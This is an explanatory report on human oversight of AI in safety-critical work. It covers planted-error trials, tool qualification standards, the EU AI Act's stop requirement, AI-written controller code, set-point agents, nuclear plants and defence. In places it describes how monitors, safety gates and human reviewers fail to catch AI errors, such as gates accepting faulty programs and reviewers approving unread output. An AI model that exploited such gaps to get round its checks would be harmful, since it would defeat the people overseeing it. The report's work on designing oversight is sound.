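A handover drill removes the AI and leaves people to continue the work. In one version, an operator takes over a simulated reactor while an observer records how long she takes to stabilise it and how far the temperature strays. In a design office, the AI becomes unavailable for a day without warning. An engineer produces the next calculation from the source documents, and a colleague checks it for errors. The office should measure the same tasks before it introduces the AI, because otherwise it can't tell whether skills have declined.

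The remedy for a failed drill depends on why it failed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what people need to intervene: authority, relevant skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation, and coordination where several people share the job. More training won't help an operator whose account lacks permission to stop the agent, or one who waited because she thought the control room had already stopped it.

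### Review time and approval rate

Trials test only a sample of decisions, but the review software can record every one. An engineer reading 250 words a minute needs about 12 minutes to read a 3,000-word artefact, so if she approves it after 90 seconds, she can't have read it in full. The project should compare review times with the length and difficulty of each artefact, then look for periods when review times fall and approvals rise.

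The number of completed reviews would not reveal the problem, because overloaded reviewers keep approving at the usual rate, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out.

Review time is easy to manipulate, because an engineer can leave a file open without reading it. If managers set a minimum time, the log will show that time, but the reviews may not improve. Review times are more useful for choosing where to plant the next errors.

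Reviewers may also hurry because their instructions give them reason to. In *Counting the Bandages*, the instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each escaped error as ten hours. A full check of nine lookups takes 27 minutes, so it saves time only if the error rate exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. A reviewer who applied those figures to work with a 2% error rate would sensibly skip checks. If an escaped error counted as 1,000 hours, full checking would save time at any error rate above 0.045%.

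Defects found after human review provide another check on how well the review worked. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record, for each AI-made output, what kind of human review it received, how much AI helped with the review, what defects the output had and when somebody found them. If reviewers found 18 defects and later tests found another six, the reviewers caught at most 75% of the defects, because some may still be undiscovered.

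### When a tool needs qualification

Tool qualification is the process of showing that engineers may rely on a software tool without fully checking its output. The amount of evidence they need depends on how much harm an error in the tool could do and how likely somebody is to catch it.

In aviation, DO-330 defines the process for qualifying tools used to develop airborne software. Tan explains that the required qualification level depends on how the tool could affect the development work and how critical the software is. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, assigns levels from TQL-1 (the most demanding) to TQL-5. A tool that could put an error into software whose failure would be catastrophic needs TQL-1. A tool that can only miss an error needs TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the software is highly critical and the team uses the tool's result to justify skipping other checks.

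A team can avoid qualifying a tool by verifying its output. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, applies this principle to AI tools. A tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but it does if they rely on it without such verification. Verification will usually be the practical choice for an LLM, because qualification under DO-330, which dates from 2011, depends on testing a tool against stated requirements. That suits a compiler better than a model whose output varies between runs.

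ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars, rates the two considerations separately. Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce an error nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection runs from TD1, for high confidence that the process would prevent or detect the error, to TD3, for little confidence. A tool rated TI2 and TD1 gets tool confidence level TCL1, which requires no qualification. A TI2 tool rated TD2 or TD3 gets TCL2 or TCL3 respectively, and the team must qualify it.

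For a tool that can affect safety, the entire saving therefore depends on the claim that somebody will catch its errors. In the experiments described earlier, people missed most dangerous commands and operators became used to harmless warnings, which gives good reason to doubt that having qualified engineers review all output justifies entering TD1. A team that relies on such review should support the claim with a planted-error trial using the same engineers and tool under the normal workload. The standard sets no numerical threshold for "high" confidence, but a lower limit of 73% would be hard to describe as high unless later checks also catch many of the remaining errors.

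### NVIDIA's reviewer tool

NVIDIA has applied this classification to an AI tool that reviews software requirements for DriveOS, its operating system for vehicles. Di Miscio and Saracino (2026) describe the tool in *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, a set of slides dated 10 June. Both work for NVIDIA, so this is the developer's own account.

NVIDIA's tool is meant to address a shortage of reviewers. A product has thousands of artefacts, which form tens of millions of pairs that could contradict each other, and NVIDIA estimates that checking everything by hand would take tens of thousands of engineering days. The tool checks whether requirements are correct, complete, consistent and properly broken down into smaller ones. It flags possible defects but can't edit the text, and an engineer decides what to do. Of its eight processing phases, five are deterministic, two are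 mixed and one relies mainly on LLMs. NVIDIA tunes the tool to miss as few defects as possible and accepts more false alarms as a result.

Di Miscio and Saracino rate the tool TI2 because it could mask an error in a requirement. They rate it TD1 based on its design, checks on its input and output, rules for its use and later development activities. From these two ratings, they expect it to reach TCL1. They also sensibly rule out using the tool's findings as the only evidence that the requirements are adequate.

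The weak point is a defect that the tool fails to flag. Ordinary software can detect a damaged input file, but a missed defect produces no alert for anyone to notice. Di Miscio and Saracino recognise this danger and list automation bias and complacency among the risks, but they report no detection rate for the tool or for the engineers who use it.

An invented example shows why both rates matter. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 70% of defects. The tool flags 60% of them, and she confirms 95% of those. If she reads the unflagged requirements as carefully as before, the combined detection rate is

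0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 85%

If she relies on the tool and finds only 20% of the defects it missed, the rate is

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 65%

The engineer would then do worse with the tool than without it, even though the tool never changed the text. A trial should therefore compare engineers working with and without the tool, and report separately how many of the unflagged defects they find. The trial should include deleted requirements, because the AI systems in Litvak's trial handled omissions badly.

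NVIDIA plans to later introduce AI that writes requirements, with the reviewer tool there to catch errors and people supervising both. That change would call for a new classification, because a tool that writes requirements can introduce errors directly. A reviewer built on a similar model may also share the writing tool's blind spots.

### What Article 14 requires, and from when

Tool qualification mainly concerns work before release, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns high-risk AI systems in use. It requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure so that it can "come to a halt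 in a safe state".

*The Law of Stop* (2026) says this last provision is the only one in the Act that requires a built-in ability to halt. It criticises the scholarship on human oversight for focusing on the supervisor, who may take the blame without having real control, and neglecting the design of the stop. It also points out that the safest design is sometimes a system that stops itself first and then calls a person. The reactor's automatic trip works this way. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate or maximum stop delay, so a provider has to justify its own figures.

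The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties and changed how they reach some industries.

| High-risk AI in | How Article 14 applies | From |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Products in Annex I, Section A, such as pressure equipment, lifts and medical devices | Directly, unless the Commission limits it because product law gives equal protection | 2 August 2028 |
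| Machinery, now in Section B | Through requirements that the Commission must add to the machinery regulation | 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Aircraft and cars, also in Section B | Through sector rules, for which the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account | When the sector rules apply |

A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting these duties until it changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A plant could therefore install a new AI system in 2029 that is exempt from Article 14, so its assessor should ask when the provider first sold the model.

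The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether many AI systems are high-risk. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The recitals exclude systems meant solely for purposes such as convenience, user assistance or better performance, but the definition also covers any component whose failure endangers health and safety. A supplier may describe the reactor's agent as a tool for saving energy, yet the agent could overheat the reactor by closing a valve. An assessor should ask for a failure analysis before accepting that the agent isn't a safety component.

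An LLM that only drafts bracket calculations in a design office usually falls outside Article 14, because it is neither a safety component nor a listed product. Its errors can still reach the finished machine, so the assessor has to rely on product-safety law, the industry's standards and the project's own trials instead.

### EASA's levels of human and AI authority

EASA classifies aviation AI by how much authority people give it. Its March 2024 guidance covers Levels 1 and 2. A proposed new issue (EASA, 2026), which was open for comment until 12 August, adds Level 3. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) summarises the proposal's sublevels. The last column of the table is a suggestion, not part of EASA's scheme.

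| Level | Division of authority | Trial that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI processes information with no direct user and no link to a decision | Checks of the data |
| 1A, 1B | AI informs a person (1A) or helps her choose (1B), and she decides | Planted errors in its information and advice |
| 2A | AI decides or acts under human oversight, within a fixed division of tasks | Stop drills and handover |
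| 2B | AI and person share a goal and divide tasks as they go | Handover while the division of tasks is changing |
| 3A | AI acts with full authority, and a remote person intervenes when alerted | Time from alert to effective remote control |
| 3B | AI acts with no human involved | Tests of the automatic safeguards |

In EASA's example of Level 2B, an AI system manages speed during a descent while the pilot manages attitude and trim. Either can take over a task during the flight, but only one may have it at a time. A drill for this arrangement should test whether the pilot always knows which tasks are hers.

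For Level 3, the proposal includes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system imitates a watchful human. According to the blog post, EASA intends this to satisfy Article 14. That is hard to reconcile with the article's wording, which calls for oversight by natural persons, although regulators only have to take the article into account when writing aviation rules. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" isn't enough, and tells authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

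### Functional-safety documents on AI

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems, such as the reactor's trip, working correctly. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, addresses AI in such systems, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it in full. The report notes that the mature functional-safety standards did not cover AI and that some forbade it.

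The report sorts AI by use and by technology. At usage level A, AI is part of the safety-related system, and at level B, engineers use it only during development. At level C, AI can affect a safety function indirectly, and at level D it can't because engineers have kept the two apart. Class I technology can meet existing standards, and Class II can do so with additional methods. Nobody knew of adequate methods for Class III when the report appeared. Deep-learning models are likely to be in Class II or III.

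An LLM that drafts code for the trip is at level B, although engineers can still verify the code by conventional methods. The agent that adjusts the reactor's cooling looks like level D because it is separate from the trip, but it may belong at level C. Its mistakes could make the trip operate more often, and the report gives a change in the demand on a safety system as an example of level C. If the agent's model is in Class III, the report offers no adequate method at level C. A designer can respond by limiting the agent's commands so that they can't affect how often the trip operates.

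ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, with actual requirements. Its planned scope includes AI that helps engineers design, develop and verify safety functions, which could cover reviewer tools like NVIDIA's. The German standards body DIN lists Part 1 as a project on its page *Artificial intelligence*. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

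These documents don't carry the same authority, and a supplier who claims to comply with all of them may be relying partly on drafts.

| Status | Documents |
|---|---|
| Binding law, with some duties still to take effect | AI Act as amended in 2026; EU machinery and aviation regulations |
| Published standards, which bind when a regulator, contract or approval plan calls for them | DO-178C, DO-330, ISO 26262 |
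| Published guidance without requirements of its own | ISO/IEC TR 5469; EASA's 2024 concept paper |
| Drafts and proposals | TS 22440; EASA's Proposed Issue 03; EASA's proposed specifications on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07 |

### Evidence an assessor should ask for

- A list of the decisions that people make, with the authority, information and time they have for each
- Planted-error results by type of fault and by reviewer, with confidence intervals and false rejections
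- Details of who chose the planted faults, how rare they were and how long reviewers had
- The record of every stop drill, including failed and cancelled ones, with a pass limit fixed beforehand
- Measurements showing that the equipment, and not only the agent, reached its safe state
- Handover results, compared with a baseline from before the AI arrived
- Review times and approval rates, with the defects that people found later
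- The classification of each tool, with test results behind any claim that engineers will catch its errors
- The legal category of each AI system, the date its duties begin and the failure analysis behind any claimed exemption
- The exact versions of the model, instructions and software in the trials, and the changes that require new ones

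## Applying the design in industrial plants

How much of this evidence a plant needs depends on what its AI can change. A language model that summarises maintenance reports may mislead a planner, but one that can write to a controller may open a valve by mistake, so the plant needs more evidence for it.

### Where language models sit in a plant

Engineers commonly describe a plant's computers with the Purdue model, which arranges them in levels from the equipment up to the head office. The lower levels are operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. The top two levels are business IT. The table follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies.

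| Level | What it contains | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplies data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models that detect anomalies |
| 2 | Control-room screens and systems that supervise one process or line | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, such as the store of past readings | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
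| 4 and 5 | Business networks | LLMs and AI agents that help with business processes and analyse plant data |

According to CISA, predictive machine learning is typical of Levels 0 to 3 and LLMs of Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. This separation is less complete than it appears in the table, because an LLM that writes controller code may run on an office computer while its code ends up at Level 1. Researchers have also let LLM agents change target values in a working plant. A plant should therefore classify an AI tool by the lowest level its output can reach, whatever computer it runs on.

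### The joint guidance on AI in operational technology

The guidance has four principles. The first is to understand AI, which includes training staff to check its output against other sensors or their own senses. The second is to consider whether the plant needs AI at all, since an established tool may do the job. Owners should also find out what AI their suppliers have built into equipment, and keep the ability to switch it off. The third is governance and assurance, which includes testing AI away from production first and setting thresholds for returning to a system without AI. The fourth is to build in oversight and failsafe practices.

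CISA warns that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and LLMs can invent plausible but false information. CISA uses "safety" only for functional safety, so the warning covers letting an LLM decide whether to shut down a reactor, but not using one to draft code or propose a new operating temperature. CISA gives no test for telling a safety decision from an ordinary one. A cautious plant could count any decision as a safety decision if a wrong answer could hurt somebody and no independent protection would prevent the harm.

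CISA recommends different human involvement for passive and active AI. Passive AI only makes recommendations, which can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. Active AI influences control directly, and problems can grow before operators notice them, so CISA advises limiting active control without a human in the loop. A safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the plant's state can trigger an intervention point if AI updates the control logic.

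For oversight, the plant lists every AI component and everything that relies on it, logs inputs and outputs, and sets safe operating bounds. The AI has its own identity in the logs, so an investigator can tell its commands from an operator's. The failsafe measures include ways to bypass or replace the AI and to return to conventional automation or manual control. Engineers also add the AI's possible failures to the plant's safety procedures and incident plans.

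Under the guidance, owners should also compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose an AI monitor checks 200 pumps a day and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones. It raises about two false alarms a day, or 60 a month. If one pump fails each month, an operator who investigates every alarm will nearly always find nothing wrong and may stop looking carefully before a real fault occurs.

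All of this is voluntary, and the guidance sets no maximum delay or minimum detection rate. A plant has to choose its own figures and support them with the trials and drills described earlier.

### From a written request to a running controller

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small industrial computer that repeatedly reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. Each cycle, called a scan, may take a tenth of a second or a full second. Engineers often write the program in a language called Structured Text.

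In a typical request from *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025), the written description of a fertiliser plant allows acid to flow into a reactor only when the reactor's level is between 20% and 90%. An AI-written program for this rule could go through seven steps.

1. **Request.** An engineer settles what the sentence leaves open, such as what the valve should do if the level sensor fails.
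2. **Generation.** The LLM receives the request with the project's signal names and standard program blocks, and writes the code.
3. **Compilation.** The compiler rejects malformed statements, unknown names and mismatched data types.
4. **Formal verification.** A program called a model checker searches for any sequence of inputs that would break a stated property, such as "the acid valve is never open at a level of 90% or more". An engineer approves the property beforehand.
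5. **Simulation.** The code runs on simulated inputs, and software compares its outputs with the expected ones.
6. **Approval.** An engineer reads the code and the results, including any check that returned no verdict.
7. **Download.** Software confirms that the file is the approved version and loads it into the controller. Engineers then test it on the equipment and keep the old program ready.

Any edit sends the program back to step 3. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule in a coding agent for the Chinese manufacturer Midea and the robot maker KUKA. After an edit, the software cancels all earlier verdicts instead of asking the agent which ones still apply. The agent gets at most two repair attempts for each check, and editing the code doesn't reset the count.

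A consultant writing in I&C's *The AI skills every engineer now needs* (2026) says that only people should do safety calculations and give final design approval. The seven steps leave approval with the engineer. But she has little time to repeat the automatic checks, so she needs to know which faults they miss.

### What the checks miss

Compilation is the weakest check on generated control programs. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 301 small control tasks and compared each program's outputs with those of a reference program after every scan. In tests of four generation methods, 84% of the programs compiled but only 72% behaved correctly throughout. With the simplest method, a single direct request, the models succeeded on 87% of tasks whose reference program had at most 20 lines and 49% of tasks whose reference program had more than 80.

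Some faults last only a moment. In one program, a timer ran before the program had updated the motion sensor reading, so a light came on one scan late and then behaved normally. The researchers examined 157 programs that compiled and ran but gave wrong outputs. Testing only the final outputs would have missed 98 of them, and testing every fifth scan would have missed 34. A late light is harmless, but simulation has to compare every scan because a wrong signal lasting one scan could start a motor.

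Formal verification is stronger where it works. Tu and colleagues used a model checker as an external check and found that it returned no result on any of the 174 properties for programs with a common type of timer. Delays are common in industrial control, so this check may be unavailable for the programs that worry an engineer most. The properties themselves can also be wrong. Engineers who audited the 117 standalone tasks had to revise 53 of them to fix defects including wrong constants, contradictions and unclear requirements.

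| Study | Tasks | Result | Faults that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koziolek and colleagues | 65 sections of ten plant descriptions, one model | 98.6% of the main control connections correct | Two wrong connections; 5 of 173 alarm settings wrong |
| Tu and colleagues | 117 standalone programs and 65 inside larger projects, seven models | 72.6% of standalone programs passed; project programs averaged 52.2 out of 100 when run | Missing outputs and wrong values |
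| Chen and colleagues | 301 standalone programs, eight models | 72% correct with four existing methods, 83% with the researchers' own | Errors in updating outputs, arithmetic and timing |

These pass rates need careful interpretation. In the test by Tu and colleagues, a standalone program passed if the model checker confirmed at least 80% of its properties. A program with five properties could therefore pass while violating one, which would be unacceptable if that property required the acid valve to stay shut. The score for project programs left out alarm and fault outputs. The newest models will probably do better than those in the three studies.

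Koziolek and colleagues found an average of one alarm error for every two plants. The LLM sometimes supplied a value that was not in the plant description and sometimes left out one that was. A compiler can't detect a wrong alarm limit, because 90% and 95% are both valid numbers. But if the plant description has a table of alarm limits, ordinary software can check every setting against it.

Asking the model to test its own work helps only a little. Chen and colleagues had models write tests from the same requirements and ran 138 sets of these tests on reference programs known to be correct. Only 75 sets accepted all the correct behaviour. Using such tests to choose among five candidate programs improved their method by only 1.6 percentage points. A plant can use AI-written tests to find faults, but it needs tests from another source before it relies on a pass.

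They also rebuilt the agent by Tu and colleagues around an older model, GPT-4o, and ran it on their 301 tasks. Its gate accepted 75 programs, of which six (8%) failed the scan-by-scan comparison. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 17%. The gate also failed to accept half of the 138 correct programs. This was a reconstruction with its own time and cost limits, so the results don't measure the companies' product. The test does show that a gate can accept wrong code even when it combines several checks, so a plant should test its own gate on programs with known faults.

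### How much engineering time the tools save

Koziolek and colleagues, who work for the automation company ABB, estimate that their tool saves 94% to 96% of the labour. They assume an engineer needs 86 to 128 minutes to program one section by hand and five minutes to tidy up the AI's version. The estimate leaves out checking whether the logic is right, which takes a median of 43 minutes. If AI-written logic takes as long to check as a colleague's, the total is 48 minutes with the tool and 128 to 171 without it, a saving of 63% to 72%. That is still large, but these times are also estimates.

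KUKA reported 45% less development time on its internal projects, but did not base this figure on a controlled comparison. One of its engineers said he had used the agent to finish a customer's program in a day, but had not yet tested it on site. Tu and colleagues leave final acceptance to plant-specific tests and commissioning led by engineers.

### An agent that changes set-points

A set-point is the value a controller is set to maintain, such as a temperature. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let LLM agents change set-points on a real air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant supplies very dry air to a test chamber, and several research groups use it every day.

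Each command passes through ordinary software that the agent can't alter. The software checks that the set-point is on the list allowed for that run and that the new value is within its range. It also checks whether an operator has changed anything recently, so that the agent doesn't overrule them. It limits the size of each change and the total change per hour, and enforces a waiting time between changes. If the command passes, the software writes the value, reads it back and records it. It also records refused commands.

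An agent limited to 1°C per change, with a ten-minute wait between changes, could still raise a temperature by 6°C in an hour. Adding a limit of 2°C per hour stops it after two changes in that hour.

The agents brought the air to its target range in 12 of 14 live runs. With only 14 runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 98%. The trial did not test whether the limits would stop a dangerous command, and the researchers were testing their own system on their institute's plant. It is still firmer evidence than a supplier's brochure, because the agents acted on real equipment.

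Joo and Kim also replayed past situations from the plant's records to see what the agents needed to know. When agents were given a written description of the plant, with its known sensor faults and earlier lessons, the share of trials in which they avoided the most tempting mistake rose by about 20 percentage points. One lesson was that a status signal can show normal operation while the drying unit is cycling abnormally. The agents used these lessons when they were in the prompt, but seldom when they had to search the operating journal for them. An engineer should therefore put known faults directly into the prompt.

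An operator who approves each change needs a short display that she can check against the plant. The example below is for the hypothetical reactor described earlier.

| Item | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Raise the temperature set-point from 60°C to 61°C |
| Evidence | The 10:40 sample contained 3% unreacted material; the target is 2% |
| Prediction | The reactor reaches 61°C in 12 minutes, with a peak of 61.6°C |
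| Limits | The agent may go no higher than 63°C; the automatic shutdown acts at 85°C |
| Doubts | The second thermometer reads 1.5°C higher |
| Undoing it | Restore 60°C; the reactor cools in about 20 minutes |
| Expiry | In five minutes, or sooner if the temperature leaves the range 59°C to 61°C |

The fifth row may be the most useful because an operator may know which thermometer to trust. Ordinary software should fill in the limits and current readings.

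### What to let the agent do

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tested an LLM agent that chose set-points every five minutes for a simulated distillation column. The agent's total error was well under half that of a conventional predictive controller when the column had to reach an unusual new target, but about ten times the controller's when something disturbed the column. The results suggest letting an agent propose new targets and leaving the response to disturbances with the conventional controller.

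Rosenthal's gate simulated each proposal and checked it against nine constraints before it could take effect. Of its 590 interventions, 534 happened because the column's normal target lay exactly on a safety limit, so the gate blocked even sensible operation. Operators would soon lose respect for a gate like this. Engineers should leave room between the normal target and the limit, or change the target, before they add an agent.

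Several other designs test a proposal before it reaches the equipment. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) treats the LLM as a planner whose every proposal must pass an external check. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), a simulator predicts the result of a plan, and software either approves the plan or returns it with reasons. If no safe plan emerges in time, the safety system takes over. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) describes a similar filter for machines that process long sheets of material. This filter also rejects changes that stay within the limits but make control worse.

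*OperAItor* (2026) compares ways to judge actions that an LLM proposes for a chemical plant, including engineering rules, simulation and a second LLM. A second LLM is the easiest to set up because it needs no simulator, but it may misunderstand the situation in the same way as the first. Rules are reliable for hazards that somebody has written down. Simulation can reveal effects that no rule covers, but only if the simulator matches the plant. If the first LLM mistakes a stuck valve for a faulty sensor, the plan will be simulated with a working valve, and it may pass the simulation but fail in the real plant. An operator should therefore confirm the diagnosis as well as the action.

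### Why the shutdown system stays separate

The automatic shutdown system is the trip described earlier, with its own sensor and valves. The agent must also be unable to change the system's settings. If it could raise the shutdown temperature from 85°C to 95°C, one mistake could both disturb the process and remove the protection against that disturbance. Engineers can send readings from the shutdown system to the agent, but any change to the system's settings should go through the plant's ordinary approval procedure and involve an independent engineer.

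Engineers should also assume that the agent will choose the worst value its limits allow, at the worst moment, and show that the shutdown system can still keep the plant safe. The plant's safety then doesn't depend on which model is running, and a supplier's update can't weaken it unnoticed.

CISA prefers designs that push data out of the OT network, so that AI tools have no permanent inbound access. This suits an advisory tool, because an operator can enter the change herself. An agent that writes set-points needs inbound access, which an attacker could also use. The plant can reduce this risk by providing a single write path and enforcing the limits on its own side of the connection.

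### Nuclear power

In *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors* (2024), Gursel, Madadi and colleagues review research on AI and human error for the US Department of Energy. They cite an estimate that human error contributes, directly or indirectly, to 70–90% of accidents in complex systems such as aircraft, ships and nuclear plants. They group the AI methods by purpose: explaining past errors, predicting new ones, recommending actions and, more recently, generating new content.

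Such estimates are a good reason to give operators better help, but they do little to justify replacing them. Accident statistics count human failures but not the accidents people prevented by noticing a fault. The estimates also vary with the definition of human error, which may include a badly written procedure.

One early use of generative AI in nuclear plants is document search. In November 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric announced that staff at its Diablo Canyon plant in California would use a generative AI tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon to search plant documents. The evidence here is a company announcement, not a trial. A worker can open the document that the tool finds and check that it is current, but she is much less likely to notice that the tool has missed a second document, such as a later warning about the same pump. A plant can test for such omissions by running searches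 for which an engineer already knows all the relevant documents.

US rules have long allowed only licensed operators to manipulate a reactor's controls. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 strategic plan for AI set out a provisional scale of autonomy. At the lower levels, AI assists or augments human decisions. Above these, AI decides under human supervision, and at the top it decides without human intervention. The scale helps the regulator prepare for applications but is not an approval of any of these uses.

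An AI adviser can weaken the licensing rule even when the plant complies with it. If an operator follows every suggestion because she has no time to assess them, the software is making the decisions even though a licensed person moves the controls. A nuclear plant that wants such an adviser should first run trials in its training simulator with errors planted in the adviser's suggestions.

### Comparing the three cases

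| | AI-written controller code | Set-point changes by an agent | Document search at a nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Easy before download; afterwards the old program can return, but any damage remains | The set-point returns at once, the process more slowly | Easy until somebody acts on the document |
| Time to intervene | Days or weeks | Minutes, or only seconds after a serious fault | Usually hours; far less in an emergency |
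| Quality of checks | Strong for syntax and stated properties, weaker for timers and forgotten requirements | Strong for fixed limits, weaker for diagnosis and prediction | Easy for a document the tool finds, hard for one it misses |
| Best use of the expert | Approving requirements and properties, then reviewing what the checks can't cover | Setting the limits and confirming the diagnosis | Judging whether the document applies and what else should exist |

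Engineers have the most time and the widest choice of checks when AI writes controller code, so a plant can let it do much of the drafting there. Downloading the code to the controller needs the strictest control, because a fault missed at that step may go unnoticed for months until the conditions that trigger it occur. Having a person approve each set-point change adds little if the changes are small, easily reversed and within fixed limits. That person's time is better spent setting those limits and reviewing changes outside the usual range, which should not take effect until approved.

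The risk of document search depends on how the plant uses the answer, even though it looks like the safest application. If a plant later connects the search tool to its maintenance system so that retrieved procedures automatically become work orders, and the tool misses a warning, the error can affect the equipment without anyone having opened the document. The plant should then classify the tool again, even though the model hasn't changed.

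## Applying the design in defence

Armed forces need expert control as much as chemical plants do, but it is harder for them to maintain because enemies try to deceive the sensors that operators depend on, and secrecy keeps most outside engineers away from the software. Decision times also vary widely. An engineer may have weeks to check a program, while an air defence crew may have a minute to check a target.

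| Use | Is the AI generative? | When a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering and software work on military systems | Often, because LLMs draft code and tests | Over days or weeks, before release |
| Plans for commanders | Possibly; the US Air Force describes its experimental tools in general terms as AI and machine learning | Over minutes, between the plan and the order |
| Control of a vehicle or weapon | Not in the X-62A test aircraft or the Patriot missile system | Over seconds, or only before launch |

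LLMs could also enter the last row. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* mentions a February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, partly over the use of Anthropic's Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. It also says it is unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step military actions would fit in the Pentagon's current categories.

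### Engineering and software work

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued the instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), in force since 8 September. It encourages the use of AI but classes AI-generated code as "unverified input". A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to safety or security. All AI-written code, including scripts and automated tests, goes through the same review and security testing as hand-written code, or something similar.

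Contractors and government staff then test the software during development, and operational testers judge whether it works in realistic missions. Automated checks can provide some of the evidence, but the department must also run periodic, independent government tests of how well the software resists cyberattack. Developers remain fully accountable for AI-written code. Harper takes this to mean that staff could face consequences if things go badly (*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, 2026).

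The rules on AI don't specify whether the person who approves a safety-critical change may be the developer who prompted the AI, or whether the approver must know the discipline concerned. For a change to flight-control code, the approver should preferably be an aeronautical engineer from outside the development team. The rules cover code and tests but don't mention requirements that an AI has drafted.

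The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) notes that AI tools can now generate test suites from code. If the code contains a wrong formula, those tests would still pass, so somebody also has to write tests from the requirement.

The instruction requires a record of the models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test software. Unlike the provenance record described earlier, this one doesn't include the prompts. The Department of Defense's *Fundamentals for Designing an AI-Augmented Tool Chain* fills part of the gap by advising teams to keep versions of their prompts, log what agents do, and be able to restore earlier models and artefacts. Teams should start the record early, even though the instruction exempts research and prototype software until it moves into acquisition or operational use. By then, nobody may remember which model wrote which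 function.

Secrecy limits which AI tools engineers can use and who can review their work. They may enter non-public code, schematics or documentation only into generative AI tools that run on the department's own systems and have its approval. Software with a specific military or space use counts as controlled technical information from the start, so a university laboratory or a rival company can't normally examine it. The department partly makes up for this by sharing such code internally for reuse, which lets engineers in other programmes find faults in it. The department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation also reports independently on the systems that office oversees.

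These internal reviewers are still a smaller and more uniform group than the outside world. If the department approves only a few AI models, the developer and the reviewer will probably consult the same one, so at least one reviewer should work without AI.

Security rules can also delay realistic testing. According to the Department of Defense's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, AI output should stay away from classified and other controlled data until the team has validated its safeguards for that type of data. An article in War on the Rocks proposes isolated environments where engineers can test prototypes on read-only live mission data. This would protect the live system from a faulty prototype, much as the one-way data flow that CISA prefers protects a plant. It would not by itself provide an independent reviewer.

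A classified programme could still produce some evidence that outsiders can check. It could plant faults in unclassified software that resembles its own, and let outside assessors watch the engineers who review its classified code review this software too. This evidence would be weaker than a trial on the real code.

### AI-generated plans in the DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested AI as a planning aid in a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The first took place in Las Vegas in April 2025. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, operators and software developers spent two weeks building prototype tools for fast-moving battles.

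DASH 2 followed in August. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that the machines made recommendations in less than 10 seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams. According to the Department of War, two vendors' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy similar to people's. In one case only 70% of the recommendations were valid. The department predicted that a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%.

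No commander could review 6,000 solutions an hour, which would leave 0.6 seconds for each. Divided among 20 problems, that is about 300 solutions per problem. Collins (2026) explains in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* that the tools ranked their recommendations according to the situation and the commander's intent. The ranking therefore determines what the commander sees. If it gives too much weight to speed, she may choose among three fast, risky plans without learning that the tools also generated a slower, safer one. Her approval wouldn't correct that, so engineers need to test the ranking as well as the plans.

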